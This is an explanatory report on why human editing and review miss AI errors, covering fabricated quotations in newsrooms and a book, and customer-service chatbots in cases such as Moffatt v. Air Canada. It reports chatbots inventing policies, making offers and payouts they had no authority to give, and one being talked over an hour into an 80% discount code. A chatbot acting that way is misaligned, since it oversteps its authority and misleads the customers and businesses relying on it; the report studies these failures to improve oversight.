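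Adding more editors does little to solve this, because editors who all assume that the reporter saw the source are not checking independently. Three independent editors, each with an even chance of catching an error, would together miss one error in eight (½ × ½ × ½). But if all three wrongly assume that the reporter saw the source, a fourth editor who assumes the same will miss the error too.

Many newsrooms have no fact-checker to question a reporter's work, and those that do may not use them for every story. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of AI mistakes in the trade publication Press Gazette, includes a story that Wired published in May 2025 by a supposed freelancer, Margaux Blanchard. Wired became suspicious after an unusual request for payment and concluded that the story was an AI fabrication. It admitted that the story had not received a proper fact-check or an edit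 by a more senior editor, which first-time contributors should generally get.

Press Gazette's list covers only mistakes that became public, and newspapers publish corrections more readily than most businesses do. Readers can't tell from the list how often newsroom checks fail, but they can learn from many entries which check was missing.

### Summaries that became quotations

In April 2026, The New York Times published a quotation falsely attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's opposition. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. In the invented quotation, he called members of parliament who had switched parties "turncoats" and told them to resign and stand for election again. In the real speech the Times later quoted, he said constituents should be able to petition to remove such members.

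An editor who followed Canadian politics might have found the invented version convincing, because Poilievre had criticised these politicians. But it changed what he was asking for. The reporter could have caught this by searching the speech for the words. The Times corrected the article on 1 May, more than two weeks after publishing it. In its note, the newspaper said that the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the AI tool returned". It also said that it had "learned" of the error, but not from whom.

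A similar mistake at the technology site Ars Technica shows how a paraphrase can get into a reporter's notes. Benj Edwards, its senior AI reporter, was unwell while writing about a blog post by the software engineer Scott Shambaugh. Edwards tried an experimental AI tool for extracting exact quotations, but it refused to process the post. Edwards then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words. Edwards put it in the story as a quotation without comparing it with the post.

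Tobitt reports that Ars Technica fired Edwards, apologised to Shambaugh and found no further problems when it reviewed other recent work. The blog post was public, so an editor could have checked the quotations in a few minutes, but would have needed a reason to open it.

Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the newspaper publisher Mediahuis Ireland, summarised reports with ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google Gemini, then used the summaries to write posts for a blog about journalism. Menno van den Bos, a Dutch journalist, found quotations that couldn't be verified in 15 of 53 posts (28%). NRC, a newspaper Vandermeersch had once edited, exposed the problem in March 2026.

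Van den Bos also contacted people who could tell whether the material was accurate. *Did I Really Say That?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026), by one of the people misquoted, describes a message from van den Bos about an article on an issue of the magazine. Asking the person quoted takes longer than searching a document, but it works even when no transcript exists. Vandermeersch had noticed AI-generated quotations in two articles in late 2025 but not corrected them. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch from a fellowship on journalism and society.

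Edwards and Vandermeersch both knew in general that AI could make things up, but each treated a summary as if it were the source. Edwards covered AI for a site that had warned about these tools for years, and Vandermeersch was an experienced editor. Some of the lawyers who filed invented cases, by contrast, said they hadn't known about the risk.

### When the publisher relies on a supplier

Publishers also buy finished articles from freelancers and from syndication companies, which sell the same material to many newspapers. In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer printed a summer reading list that included books that don't exist. The list came from King Features, a syndication company owned by Hearst. A freelancer had used an AI agent to produce it without telling King Features, which bans AI-generated content.

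The Sun-Times admitted that its editors had not reviewed the section before publishing it. The newspaper relied on King Features, which relied on a freelancer who had broken its rules. Apparently nobody looked up the titles, although a search of a bookshop's website would have exposed the invented ones within minutes. The Sun-Times removed the section from its digital edition and now requires material it buys from others to meet its own editorial standards. King Features stopped working with the freelancer.

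In January 2026, The New York Times published a book review that included language from The Guardian's review of the same book. The freelance reviewer, Alex Preston, had run a draft through an AI tool, which added the language. A reader recognised the overlap and told the newspaper, which added a note to the review and ended its relationship with Preston. Fact-checking would not have caught the problem, because copied text can be accurate. An editor could have spotted the copying only by knowing the Guardian review or searching for phrases from the draft. Preston could have compared the draft before and after the AI edit.

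Small publishers depend on suppliers even more. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that an operation in Iran had used ChatGPT to help place almost 100 articles in about a dozen news outlets under seven invented names. One of the articles was a column in the Port St Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida. Its publisher, David Adlerstein, received the column from a small think tank that regularly sent him material. Because of that relationship, he did not verify the author's identity. He had considered whether the column would suit the paper's readers, which is a normal editorial check but doesn't establish who wrote it.

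Editing can also hide the signs of a weak article. In 2026, Science magazine published a piece by someone impersonating the freelance journalist Caroline Williams, who seems to have used AI to write it. The original draft was "dry, clunky and badly written", according to the real Williams, and Science's editors spent several rounds making it publishable. The editors and the article's sources had communicated with the writer only by email. The editors discovered the deception three months after publication, when they saw online warnings from the real Williams. Two of the article's quotations had already appeared in other writers' stories.

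Some quotations are copied accurately but still mislead readers because the source is invented. In *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, Waugh (2026) investigated "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", whose advice had appeared in the media more than 30 times in recent months. Press Gazette found no sign of the therapist's practice online and could not verify that Nicolaou exists. Qwoted, a service that puts journalists in touch with experts, has removed the profile.

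Editors are less likely to question a contributor whom other outlets have already published. The Canadian magazine Policy Options accepted an article by "Daniel Robson", apparently an AI-generated persona, partly because other Canadian outlets had published work under that name. Its editor, Les Perreaux, said that "publication itself becomes a credential". The Ottawa Citizen, which had published Robson three times, now requires new opinion writers to meet a staff journalist in person and pose for a photo. This should keep out fake personas, but real contributors can still submit articles containing made-up facts.

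### What newsroom policies require

Some newsrooms ban AI from writing articles, while others allow it if a person reviews the result. The Financial Times generally bans using generative AI to write text for publication, but allows approved exceptions in unusual circumstances. The Sydney Morning Herald also bans AI from writing stories. The Wall Street Journal tells readers that a journalist reviews work that includes AI material before publication.

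A ban works only if contributors know about it and follow it. The Australian site Crikey removed four articles by a contributor who had used ChatGPT to proofread and suggest phrasing. Its editor, Sophie Black, admitted that Crikey had never sent the contributor its guidelines. In August 2026, the Financial Times had to add a note to an opinion article because its author, a Harvard professor, had used AI to shorten a draft. Neither case shows that the articles contained false statements. An editor who asks only whether someone used AI may spend time on a harmless grammar correction without checking where a statistic came from.

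The Danish newspaper Berlingske bans AI from producing articles directly but allows it for research and summaries, provided a journalist works through the results. In May 2026 it suspended a journalist over an article with fabricated and misquoted sources. An AI tool was supposed to summarise expert quotations from an earlier Berlingske article, but it never received the article and produced made-up results. Berlingske removed seven paragraphs and corrected two quotations. Someone could have caught the errors by comparing the summary with the earlier article.

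Politiken, another Danish newspaper, had a tool for creating fact boxes from its archive. But someone used an open AI tool for a box about an author, and the box included false claims about the author's prizes and books. Amalie Kestler, the editor-in-chief, said nobody had fact-checked it afterwards, contrary to the guidelines. In its published correction, Politiken instead linked the errors to tests of its new archive tools, but also acknowledged that nobody had properly done the required human check.

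A journalist can satisfy a rule that requires "review" or "approval" just by reading the text through. Ars Technica's rules are now more precise. Reporters may not use AI to generate, extract or summarise anything that they then attribute to a named source. The material must come from interviews, transcripts, published statements or documents that the reporter has reviewed. If Edwards had followed this rule, it would have prevented the Shambaugh error, but it also prohibits some useful searches. A less strict rule could let reporters use AI to find a quotation, as long as they copied the words from the original.

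### Errors that remained after editing

Some mistakes suggest that nobody read the final text. In May 2026, The Telegraph published a story about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that included a paragraph, seemingly from a chatbot's reply, offering two extra subheadings to maintain a "broadsheet pace". Bristol Live, a regional news site, left a similar reply at the end of a Facebook post, where users spotted it. Marie Claire Australia published an AI tool's comment on its own wording. The magazine's publisher said the reporter had followed the company's AI policy, so readers can learn little about a company's checks from its policy on permitted uses.

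A read-through would normally catch leftovers like these. The editors may have skipped it, or someone may have pasted in new text after the last reading. Either way, outlets that miss a chatbot's note about subheadings probably didn't check the facts in the same passage.

An article on the website Space Daily opened with "Now I have all the verified sources I need," an AI's comment on its own work that doesn't show that anyone had verified anything. After an investigation by the news site Futurism, Space Daily's owner, Brown Brothers Media, said that human editors now review and approve its articles.

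Careful editing can miss errors too. In late 2022, the technology site CNET began testing its own AI tool on 77 short explanations of financial topics. Editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the AI drafts before publication. After someone pointed out factual errors in one article, the team rechecked all 77 and issued corrections to 41 (53%). CNET's figure comes from a check of the whole batch, whereas Press Gazette's other cases include only mistakes that somebody noticed.

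Tobitt quotes CNET's editor-in-chief as saying that only a "small number" needed substantial correction. Others had incomplete company names, transposed numbers or vague language, so the 53% isn't the share of articles with a serious falsehood. CNET gave no comparable figure for articles written without AI. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but the weakness in CNET's editing didn't depend only on the tool. A transposed interest rate looks as plausible as the correct one, so an editor has to check the source to catch it.

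### A book that went through five rounds of editing

Book publishers have more time than newspapers. Steven Rosenbaum, an American media entrepreneur, took four years to produce *The Future of Truth: How AI Reshapes Reality*, including 15 months of human editing. The book still contained invented quotations when it came out in May 2026.

Most of what is known about the editing comes from Rosenbaum's own account, published in Fortune as the author was trying to rebuild trust in the book. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, reports five rounds of editing and over 4,000 tracked changes. Editors and proofreaders asked questions and challenged citations, but 26 quotations later proved unreliable.

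Five days after publication, New York Times reporter Ben Mullin phoned to ask for the source of a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military research agency. The newspaper examined sections of the book, asked the people quoted whether they had said the words, and found more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations.

The Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, a reprint of the Times report, gives four of their answers:

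| Person quoted | What was wrong | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | Swisher never said it | Asking for the source, or asking Swisher |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | Two quotations do not appear in the Barrett book cited, and Barrett says they are also scientifically wrong | Searching the cited book |
| Meredith Broussard, professor at New York University | The words are real but come from a 2023 radio interview, not the Broussard book cited | Searching the cited book |
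| Lee McIntyre, philosopher | The first part is accurate, but McIntyre doesn't recall ever using the phrase in the second | Comparing every word with the original |

McIntyre's case is the easiest to miss. A checker who found the first few words in the source might have stopped there. The ideas were also consistent with McIntyre's own work, according to McIntyre, so a subject expert reading the manuscript would have had no reason to question them, though the expert could have objected to Barrett's supposed views on emotion.

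Rosenbaum disclosed in the acknowledgements that ChatGPT and Claude had helped with research, writing and editing. Rosenbaum says the early AI errors were easy to catch because they included dead web addresses, false document numbers and quotations with no source. The errors that got through read well. Rosenbaum also says that AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. If so, a quotation could have been correct when an editor checked it but wrong when the book went to print. The Washington lawyer whose brief had new quotations in it after going through editing software described the same problem.

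Rewriting can't be the whole explanation, though. Broussard's words were genuine but attributed to the wrong source, which looks more like a research error. The 4,000 tracked changes also don't show how many sources the editors opened. An editor can challenge a citation and accept a confident answer from the author without checking the source.

Rosenbaum knew that AI made up quotations. *When AI becomes the deceiver in the room*, which discusses the book and its author's use of AI, reports that when Rosenbaum gave ChatGPT a transcript and asked for five good quotations, it too often returned some that weren't in the transcript. The safe response would have been to search the transcript for every quotation.

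Accounts differ on the number of faulty quotations. The podcaster Harbinger (2026) reports in *Steven Rosenbaum* that about 20 fabricated quotations got past some 30 people who worked on the book. The higher figure of 26 may include real quotations with the wrong source, like Broussard's, but neither account breaks down its total.

A spot check would probably have exposed the problem before publication. The book has more than 400 citations. Suppose 400 of them support quotations, 26 of which are faulty. An editor who compared 20 random quotations with their sources would have had about a 75% chance of finding at least one faulty quotation. At five minutes each, this would have taken less than two hours. Checking all 400 would have taken about 33 hours, which is not much for a four-year project.

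Rosenbaum paid for a page-by-page correction, confirmed Swisher's words with her, and published a revised edition that quotes her correctly. Harbinger reports that Rosenbaum now advises treating a citation as the start of a fact-check, which means opening every link an AI tool supplies and confirming that the exact words appear on the page.

### The time available for each story

Rosenbaum's editors had months to check the text, but one person's output at the business news site Quartz suggests that each article there can get only minutes of checking. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, found at least 52 articles under the name of Cris Tolomia on 8 October 2026, on subjects from dog breeds to cybersecurity, and estimates Tolomia's total output at about 20,000 words a day. Most of the site's AI-assisted content is rewritten from other outlets' reporting.

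In an eight-hour day with no breaks, 52 articles leave about nine minutes for each:

480 minutes ÷ 52 = 9.2 minutes

At 20,000 words a day, the average article is about 385 words long. Reading it once at 240 words a minute takes just over a minute and a half. That leaves less than eight minutes to choose the story, prompt the AI, write a headline, check any facts and publish. At the *HalluHard* students' pace of about five minutes per claim, Tolomia could check perhaps one difficult claim per article. A 12-hour day would allow about 14 minutes per article.

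These calculations assume that Tolomia does all the work, but other people may edit the articles before publication. Checking a rewrite is also usually easier than checking original research, because a single source contains most of the facts. Someone could compare a short article with that source in a few minutes, but this would only confirm that the AI had copied the facts correctly. If the source was wrong, Quartz would repeat the error, and the schedule leaves little time to call anyone to check.

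The calculation shows that a publisher can plan to publish so many articles that it can't check their sources properly, whatever its policy requires. It doesn't show that any of the 52 articles contained a mistake. Other businesses can do the same calculation before deciding how much AI text to publish. If a company wants 20 product pages a day and each takes 15 minutes to check, someone has to spend five hours a day checking them.

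### Trials with safeguards

The Daily Beast, an American news site, tried using AI to write 150-word summaries that it calls "cheats". The experiment had safeguards, but an error still got through (Arana, 2026, *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*). Short summaries should be among the easiest AI texts to check, because the editor already has the original story.

One error isn't enough to judge the trial a failure without knowing how many summaries the AI wrote, how serious the error was and how often human writers make mistakes in the same format. But the Daily Beast was running a limited experiment on short texts, and newsrooms are likely to watch an experiment more closely than a year-old routine. When a business moves from a careful trial to everyday use, its checks will therefore probably weaken unless it sets aside time for them.

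Some journalists are building a publication around checking AI drafts. In October 2026, Glenn Kessler, who spent nearly 15 years rating the truth of politicians' statements, announced Sourcebase News with the Pulitzer Prize-winning reporter Ron Suskind. Kessler (2026) writes in *We're Putting Our Reputations on the Line* that some articles will begin as AI-generated text, which experienced journalists will edit and verify. Reporters will write the others themselves, using AI to search large collections of documents. The second approach still needs a source check, but the reporter starts with a document to check against. The venture is too new to have a record of corrections, so there is no real evidence yet of whether its checks work.

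## How can a business check a chatbot that answers customers at once?

Staff can limit errors in a chatbot's live answers by testing it before launch, restricting the text it draws on, blocking risky topics, taking over difficult conversations and reading a sample of transcripts afterwards. A business can also have a second AI model screen each reply, though that model may make mistakes too.

A dispute over two airline tickets produced one of the most detailed public records of a chatbot's wrong answer. It shows that a customer can rely on a false reply within hours, and that the business can take a long time to admit the mistake.

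### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of their ticket being issued.

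The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to another page on Air Canada's website with the opposite rule, that the airline did not give the discount once travel was complete. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, booked the outbound flight that day and the return flight on 16 November, and applied for the discount on 17 November.

Air Canada refused to pay. In February 2023, almost three months after the conversation, Moffatt emailed the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An employee admitted that it contained "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page, and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

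Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission" (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers, 2024). Rivers held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

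Rivers also found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". The airline argued that the correct rule was on the linked page, but it didn't explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the website against another. The decision doesn't specify what reasonable care required, so a business can't use it to decide how many tests or transcripts would be enough.

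The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the two flights would have cost at the reduced fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The published calculation contains two addition errors of C$10 each, both in the airline's favour. Without them, the damages would have been C$670.88.

### What the ruling does and doesn't establish

*Moffatt* is a small-claims ruling and binds no other court. The tribunal is an online body that handles some claims of up to C$5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Business Law Today calls the ruling a "helpful reminder" of companies' responsibility for their AI tools but notes that it "is not a court decision". A business with clear terms of sale might also defend itself better than Air Canada did. The airline referred to its terms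 but didn't give the tribunal the relevant part, so Rivers rejected that defence.

The decision does not establish what kind of software the chatbot was, because Air Canada provided no information about it. The conversation took place less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many website chatbots still chose from replies that people had written. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), an article in Fortune, quotes an executive who lists Air Canada among companies with hallucinating chatbots. But an employee could have written the wrong sentence or copied it from an old policy.

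In January 2026, China's Hangzhou Internet Court reached a different result in a case about a different kind of product, a general AI app. A user had asked the app about a university, and it gave false information about the campus. When the user objected, the app promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested suing. Sixth Tone reports that the user sued for nearly 10,000 yuan. The court dismissed the claim and held that the promise did not bind the app's developer.

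The two rulings can be reconciled. An airline's customer has good reason to believe what the airline's website says about its own fares, but nobody could reasonably expect an AI developer to guarantee its chatbot's answers about universities. The developer's conduct also mattered in China. According to Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, developers there have successfully defended claims when they could show clear warnings to users and reasonable technical safeguards.

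A warning that replies may be wrong leaves customers to check them. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article for a Syracuse University law journal, Hinojosa argues that such a warning shouldn't let a business avoid responsibility, because customers can't tell which of a chatbot's promises someone has authorised. A business that relies on a warning therefore takes a legal risk, and its customers may still act on a wrong answer.

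### Testing before launch

Staff can test a chatbot by asking it questions from old emails and phone calls and comparing each reply with the business's own policies. An airline's questions would naturally include whether a passenger can claim a bereavement fare after travelling. Comparing the reply with the bereavement page would have taken a few minutes and exposed Air Canada's error, whichever kind of software produced the reply.

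Many chatbots can give different replies to the same question, so one correct reply isn't enough. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong returns period one time in 20. A tester who asks once has a 95% chance of getting a correct reply and moving on. One who asks 20 times has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one wrong reply:

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

Repeating every question 20 times would take too long, but a business could do it for the few where a mistake would be expensive. Testers also need to vary the wording, since customers won't use the exact phrases in the policy.

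Tests miss questions that nobody thought to ask, and they often miss what happens in a long conversation. Hinojosa describes a case from a small UK business, based on an anonymous Reddit post from February 2026 that nobody seems to have verified. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading the business's chatbot to create a discount and keep increasing it. The chatbot had no authority to give discounts, but it offered 80% off and generated a code. The customer then placed an order worth more than £8,000.

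A tester who asked whether the shop had any discounts and was told no would have missed this problem. To find it, the tester would have to act like a determined customer by asking again, inventing a reason for special treatment, or claiming that an employee had already agreed. Even an hour of this testing covers only a few of the ways a conversation can go.

Test results also go out of date. A reply that was correct in May is wrong in June if a shop changes its delivery charge and nobody updates the chatbot. A business that bought its chatbot ready-made may not know when the supplier switches to a different AI model. Repeating the most important test questions every week, and after any change to prices or policies, would catch some of these errors.

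### Limiting answers to approved text

The strictest way to control a chatbot's answers is to have staff write them all and let the software only choose among them. The chatbot then can't invent a policy. It can still choose the wrong answer, such as the returns policy for clothes when the customer asked about a mattress, and it can't help with unusual questions.

Retrieval-augmented generation, the method behind many legal research tools, is more flexible when applied to a business's own documents. Customers can ask about several things at once and get one answer. But the model can leave out an exception or make up something plausible where the documents have a gap.

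Both methods depend on the approved text being right. Sandle (2026) observes in *Q&A* that fast answers are worth little when they draw on fragmented or outdated information. If a shop puts a new returns policy on its website but leaves the old one in a help article, its chatbot can find either. Someone has to go through the documents and remove the contradictions. Air Canada had this kind of problem when its chatbot and its web page gave customers opposite rules.

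Even a company with AI expertise can have trouble with a support chatbot when no approved answer exists. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool made by Anysphere, found that they were being logged out when they switched between devices. One asked customer support why and received an email from "Sam", a chatbot. The email, quoted by eWeek, claimed that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature".

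There was no such policy. The user posted about it on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and other customers reported cancelling their subscriptions. Goldman writes that Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, then apologised on Reddit for the "incorrect response" and said the company was investigating a bug. The public posts appear to have alerted the company, which suggests that nobody there had spotted the false reply in its records.

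A complete set of policy documents might not have prevented this, because no policy explained the logouts. The chatbot should have replied that it didn't know, then sent a message to a member of staff. A business can test for this by asking about a fault or a rule that doesn't exist. The chatbot isn't ready for customers if it explains the imaginary rule instead of saying that it can't find one.

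Cursor's chatbot also replied by email, and customers are used to waiting for email replies. A business can have a person read AI-written emails before sending them. This takes time, but the business could limit it to replies that mention a policy or refuse a request.

### Blocking topics and limiting promises

A business may not want its chatbot to discuss risky subjects such as refunds, compensation, medical advice and legal rights. When a customer raises one of these, the chatbot gives a fixed reply and passes the question to staff.

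How well blocking a topic works depends on how the software recognises it. A filter that looks for the word "refund" will miss a customer who asks, "Can I get my money back?" A model told to avoid discussing refunds will probably recognise that question, but a persistent customer may be able to get it to ignore the instruction. Blocking also doesn't prevent false answers on subjects that seem harmless, such as logging in, which few businesses would have thought to block.

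Limiting what the chatbot can do is safer than limiting what it can say. At the small UK shop, the 80% discount code didn't work because the ordering system had never issued it, so the customer paid a deposit and typed the code into the order comments. The owner noticed it there, cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

This doesn't necessarily protect the shop from a legal claim. Hinojosa argues that courts should apply an existing rule called apparent authority, under which a business may have to honour an agreement if it led a reasonable customer to believe its representative could make one. Spending an hour pushing up a discount makes a customer's trust look less reasonable, so someone who asked once and received 20% off would have a stronger case.

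In 2026, Zack Giacomelli wanted to sell a 2021 BMW X3 back to BMW Toronto after it needed major repairs. The dealership's chatbot, "Quinn", texted him questions about the car, offered C$27,162.79 and suggested meeting that afternoon to "lock it in". According to The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, a salesperson later phoned to explain that Quinn was a chatbot and that the dealership would pay C$20,000 at most.

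The chatbot's offer was exactly what Giacomelli still owed on the car. The sales manager said an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat the debt as the price the dealership was willing to pay. Limiting the chatbot to the dealership's own records would not have prevented the error, because the figure was genuine but the chatbot misinterpreted it. Giacomelli had no obvious reason to doubt the amount, which Hughes (2026) calls "quite a reasonable offer" in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*.

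Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) reports that a dealership employee spotted the error before the sale went through, but the customer had already received the offer. The dealership agreed to pay the original amount after the broadcaster CBC asked about the case. If the chatbot had been able to collect details about the car but not name a price, a person would have had to approve the figure first.

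### Handing over to staff

A chatbot can pass a conversation to an employee when it can't find an answer, when the customer raises a blocked topic, or when the customer asks for a person. The employee can then look up the policy before replying. This works for questions the chatbot flags as difficult and for customers who already doubt its answers.

A customer who believes a chatbot's wrong answer has no reason to question it. Moffatt spoke to an Air Canada representative by phone on the day of the chatbot's reply, to ask how large the discount might be. There is no evidence that the representative mentioned whether passengers could claim it after travelling. If staff can see the earlier chat when a customer calls, they might notice a false promise.

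Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March, and 87% considered the option of reaching a person essential when a company uses generative AI for customer service. *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 27% would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. Some customers will leave without telling the business what went wrong, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that a chatbot is accurate.

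From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses to respond quickly when a customer asks for a person. They must try to connect the customer within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) quotes a report that businesses can instead schedule the conversation within one business day. A small shop with nobody on duty at night could meet that deadline the next morning, but its chatbot would keep answering until then.

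### Do companies keep enough staff?

Most companies that use AI in customer service have kept their human agents. Gartner (2025) found that 20% of 321 customer-service leaders had cut agents because of AI, while 55% had stable staffing and were handling more customers. In the same survey, 91% said senior leaders were pushing them to deploy AI, according to BizTechReports' *AI reshapes customer service strategy as leaders rethink staffing*.

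A more recent survey of 275 leaders gave almost the same result. Gibson (2026), in *AI's effect on customer service headcount*, reports that 21% had reduced the number of agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7%. If all the organisations were the same size and the others had made no AI-related cuts, this would amount to about 3.5% of all their agents:

21% × 16.7% = 3.5%

Larger cuts may follow. Gartner (2026) reported in April that 31% of service leaders had made or were planning AI-driven layoffs of frontline staff by early 2027. But 85% were adding new tasks to agents' jobs, and 75% were moving agents into new roles. Reading chatbot transcripts could be one of those tasks, but the percentages don't show how many companies have assigned it.

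Evidence that companies are bringing staff back is weaker. In Goldman's article, the head of a security company claims that the payments company Klarna reversed its plan to replace all its human agents after complaints about its chatbot's hallucinations, but this is an outsider's account of Klarna's reasons. Gartner (2026) predicts that half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI will rehire people for similar work by 2027, but a forecast isn't evidence that they have done so. Gartner also notes that the wider economy influenced most of the recent cuts, so some of those companies might rehire anyway.

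In a March 2025 poll of 163 service leaders, Gartner (2025) found that 95% intended to retain human agents. A company that keeps some agents could still have too few to take over when its chatbot fails, or to read what the chatbot has told customers. Published figures on how many transcripts companies read are much harder to find than figures on staffing.

### What a sample of transcripts can show

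A spot check of transcripts can find errors that the other controls missed, because it covers what real customers asked. It can't prevent the first wrong answer, and it misses rare errors more often than people might expect.

Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is wrong, and an employee checks 200 transcripts picked at random, each with one answer. The chance that any particular answer is correct is 0.999, so the chance that all 200 are correct is:

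0.999^200 = 0.82

The employee therefore has an 82% chance of finding no wrong answers, even with perfect judgement. If the chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month, about ten customers will still receive a wrong one.

The table gives the same calculation for other error rates.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers in 10,000 | Chance that 200 random answers are all correct |
|---|---|---|
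| 0.01% | 1 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 82% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 37% |
| 1% | 100 | 13% |
| 1.5% | 150 | 5% |
| 2% | 200 | 2% |

Finding no errors in 200 answers shows only that the error rate is probably below about 1.5%. If it were higher, the chance of finding no errors would be less than 5%. A business that reports "no errors found" after this check could still be giving wrong answers to more than 100 customers a month.

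For other sample sizes, if a check finds no errors, dividing three by the number of answers checked gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate. To show that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, staff would have to check about 3,000 answers and find no errors. At two minutes per answer, that would take 100 hours.

These numbers assume that the reviewer recognises every wrong answer. Air Canada's chatbot gave a clear reply with a deadline and instructions, and an employee who only read it through could easily have approved it, so reviewers need the policy open beside the transcript. If reviewers recognise only 60% of wrong answers, the chance of finding none at an error rate of 1 in 1,000 rises from 82% to about 89%. A check of 200 that finds no errors then shows only that the error rate is probably below about 2.5%.

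### Choosing which transcripts to read

A business can find more errors in the same time by reading the riskiest conversations first. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers in a month, 10 of them wrong, and 8 of those 10 are among the 500 answers about refunds. An employee who checks 200 random answers from the whole month will probably find no errors. If the employee checks 200 random refund answers instead, they can expect to find about three errors, with about a 2% chance of missing all eight.

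But the refund answers don't represent the rest, so the employee can't use them to estimate how often the chatbot is wrong overall. The employee would also miss problems in an unexpected subject, like the one at Cursor. A small random sample is still useful for both purposes.

The known cases suggest other transcripts worth reading. In very long conversations, a customer may be bargaining with the chatbot, as at the UK shop. Any reply that includes a sum of money is also worth checking, because both BMW Toronto's offer and an earlier American case involved one. In the American case, from 2024, a home warranty company's chatbot agreed to pay a Utah customer, Robert Brown, $3,000 for a new air conditioner. Brown discovered the problem when the money didn't arrive, and the company paid after a television station contacted it, according to Moneywise's *'How's that my fault?'*.

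A sudden rise in questions about one topic is another warning sign. If dozens of customers ask why they have been logged out, staff can find out the real reason and give the chatbot a correct answer. When one customer reports a false reply, someone can search the other transcripts for the same mistake and contact everyone who received it.

Customers discovered the problem at Air Canada, Cursor and the warranty company, while staff discovered it at BMW Toronto and the UK shop, where a person had to handle the sale or order before it could go through. Five publicised cases can't show how often either happens, since a business that quietly corrects a mistake has no reason to announce it. But they suggest that having a person handle the sale before payment can catch some errors that transcript checks miss.

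The sooner someone reads a transcript, the more harm they can prevent. Moffatt booked the outbound flight on the day of the chatbot's reply, so a check the next morning would have been too late for that ticket, but he booked the return flight five days later. If Air Canada had found the error the next day and been able to identify the customer, it could have explained before the second booking how to request the reduced fare. By the tribunal's figures, the return flight accounted for about C$340 of the loss.

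## How many errors does a human reviewer catch?

In the experiment closest to everyday business checking, doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages caught only about a third of the errors researchers had planted. People do better when the source is in front of them or the errors look odd, and detection rates in some studies exceed 60%. Most of these studies tested medical staff, and comparable figures for lawyers, marketers and shop owners are hard to find.

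### Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages

In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained either a false statement or a potentially harmful omission. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal properly with each error, so the detection rate was 25% to 35%.

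The doctors' task resembles that of an employee who approves AI-drafted replies to customers. The doctors had years of medical training, more relevant training than most people have when they check a blog post. About 80% of the doctors agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload, and 75% considered the drafts safe.

Seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft without changing a word, and at least four others edited it but left the error in. A manager who saw those edits might have concluded that someone had checked the message.

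The researchers planted only four errors, so the detection rate depends heavily on which ones they chose. The study also had no comparison group of doctors writing replies without AI, so it can't show whether using AI made the final messages worse.

### Where people catch more

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects results from several other medical studies. The table lists them alongside those of the patient-message study.

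| Reviewers | What they reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 primary care doctors | AI-drafted messages with planted errors | Caught 25% to 35% |
| Clinicians with the source document beside them | AI summaries with important information missing | Found 50% of the omissions |
| 12 radiologists | Text with missing words that a reader could notice without a source | Found 42% to 92%, with an average of 62% |
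| 2 doctors | Clinical texts, some with a false statement | Judged correctly whether a text contained an error 69% and 81% of the time |

The last result includes the correct texts that the doctors rightly approved, so it isn't a detection rate. If 80 out of 100 texts are correct, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will score 80%.

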